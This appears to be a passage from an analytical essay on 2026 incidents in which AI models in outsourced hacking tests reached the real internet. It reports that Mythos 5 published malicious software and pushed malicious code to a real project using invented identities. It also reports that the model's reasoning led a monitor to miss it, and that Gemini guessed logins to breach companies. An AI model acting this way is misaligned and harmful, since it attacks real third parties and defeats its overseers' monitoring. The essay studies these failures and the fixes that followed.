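This explains why nobody spotted the breaches in the records, but not why nobody found the open connection. The connection was part of the test environment, so finding it didn't require a rare event. Someone could probably have found it by trying to load an outside web page from the test machine, which takes no hacking expertise.

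So the developers had the expertise that the intelligent-customer rule requires, but they didn't use it to supervise this contractor. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later wrote that the drive had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic found the April and May breaches in late July because OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time, since the January breach went unnoticed for about seven months and was found only because the company was preparing for an outside review.

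### Where the accounts conflict

Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The same network fault could have affected several scenarios, but then Irregular is wrong to say there was only one. Irregular's post concentrates on the coincidence of names, which doesn't explain the malicious software that Mythos 5 published. Google's account is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's, because Google counts three companies while Irregular's description of the scenario mentions only two outside sites.

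Irregular has not published a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the post heavy on "marketing spin" and accused the firm of making several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments "from all relevant customers", although Google didn't comment for another five weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July. If so, it already knew about Google both times. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but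 it could have kept Google's name secret without suggesting that every affected customer had commented.

Constantin also dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic found one from January and at least one from April.

Accounts of how Google found out also differ. Google says in The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* that it detected the incidents in July. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Both could be true if Google found the details after Irregular's warning. Qazinform adds that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because Gemini had stopped by itself. That is a weak reason for silence, because Gemini had already got into the companies' systems and other developers could have learned from the case.

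The most important disagreement is whether the models were also at fault. Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended). It revised that view in September, after finding that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

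Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by replaying the Mythos 5 run from particular points with altered evidence. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message said outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

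Anthropic could run these experiments because it had the model, the records and staff who understood its training. If it had accepted that the contractor's mistake explained everything, it would have missed a fault in its own model. It also found that it had left some alignment training out of Mythos 5, partly because staff thought the model was more usable without it. Anthropic now considers that omission a mistake.

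### One supplier for four developers

Developers share suppliers because specialists are scarce and sharing saves money, but a shared supplier can fail several customers at once. In these accidents, one fault at Irregular affected four of the largest AI companies.

Sharing doesn't necessarily make accidents more common, though. Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance per year of leaving a test network open, and four developers each use one contractor.

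| Arrangement | At least one developer affected | All four affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate contractors | 18.5% | Less than 0.001% | 0.2 |
| One shared contractor | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |

The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the contractors fail independently. Under these assumptions, sharing a contractor makes accidents rarer, but each one affects more developers, so the average number affected stays the same. Separate contractors might be smaller and less experienced, which would raise their failure rates.

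A shared supplier can also spread warnings quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after hearing from Anthropic. With separate contractors, OpenAI would have had to find the incident itself, or rely on its contractor to read Anthropic's public account and find the same fault. But this works only if at least one customer checks, and for months none of the four did. Each may have assumed that a firm its rivals trusted was managing its networks properly.

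Large accidents have effects that the average number doesn't show. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and Irregular paused the tests in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet. When one supplier works for most of the industry, a fault can interrupt safety testing at several companies in the same week. Such a supplier may also be hard to replace. StartupCafe describes Irregular as one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it, and by September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra.

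The accidents support having a second qualified supplier, even if most of the work stays with the first, but they don't show that every developer needs its own supplier.

### Accidents in other organisations' tests

The Hugging Face breach weakens the case against outsourcing because it arose in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' hacking ability, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted itself. At Irregular, the models used a connection that was already open, which a basic check would probably have found. Such a check would not have revealed the unknown flaw, so OpenAI's accident was harder to prevent.

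Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also went wrong in July. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's researchers traced them to a few connected behaviours, so they weren't 19 separate cases. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and some they couldn't, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

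In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the reviews that the institute and Anthropic published in October. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is further evidence that the model was part of the problem, regardless of who ran the test.

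The institute is also an outside tester, but it took only three days to notice the kind of problem that Irregular and the developers had missed for months. Its test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. It contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the institute knew that its models were online and had more reason to watch the traffic. Some of Irregular's breaches may also have involved too little data to stand out. METR, another outside tester, did an initial scan of its own evaluations and had found no evidence of models hacking third parties by the end of August (METR (2026)).

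Outsourcing by itself therefore doesn't explain the late discovery. Lack of checking by the customer is a better explanation, but the kind of check matters. Anthropic later tested whether its existing monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. A system that reads records after a run would have flagged two of them, but would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the network as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

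Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught all these behaviours, though this is less impressive because the company built them after seeing the incidents. But each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the monitors would have had plenty of time to act.

### Changes after the accidents

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. Tests must run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each one. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the test environment. Testers must specify in the prompt what the model may attack, and should tell it not to use the internet rather than claim there is none. A live monitor must end any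 run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic follows the same rules and has resumed both its own hacking tests and those run by outsiders.

Irregular shut down the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It plans to check fictional names against real websites before every run, since someone can register a matching domain after the test is written. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. Google said it had worked with Irregular to adjust the testing procedures. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, and is told about incidents. Meta promised a full account of what happened.

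Meta and OpenAI attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Even though Meta had used a contractor, Senator Blunt Rochester's letter asked about Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorised tests with weaker safeguards. This is some evidence against the suspicion that developers hire outsiders because they expect it to shield them from blame.

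Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's embedded team can publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These changes would probably have prevented most of the breaches at Irregular if testers had carried them out. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers, but its published rules mainly require testers to verify their own networks. If Anthropic relies on testers' word that a test is offline, it could again be the last to learn that the test has internet access.
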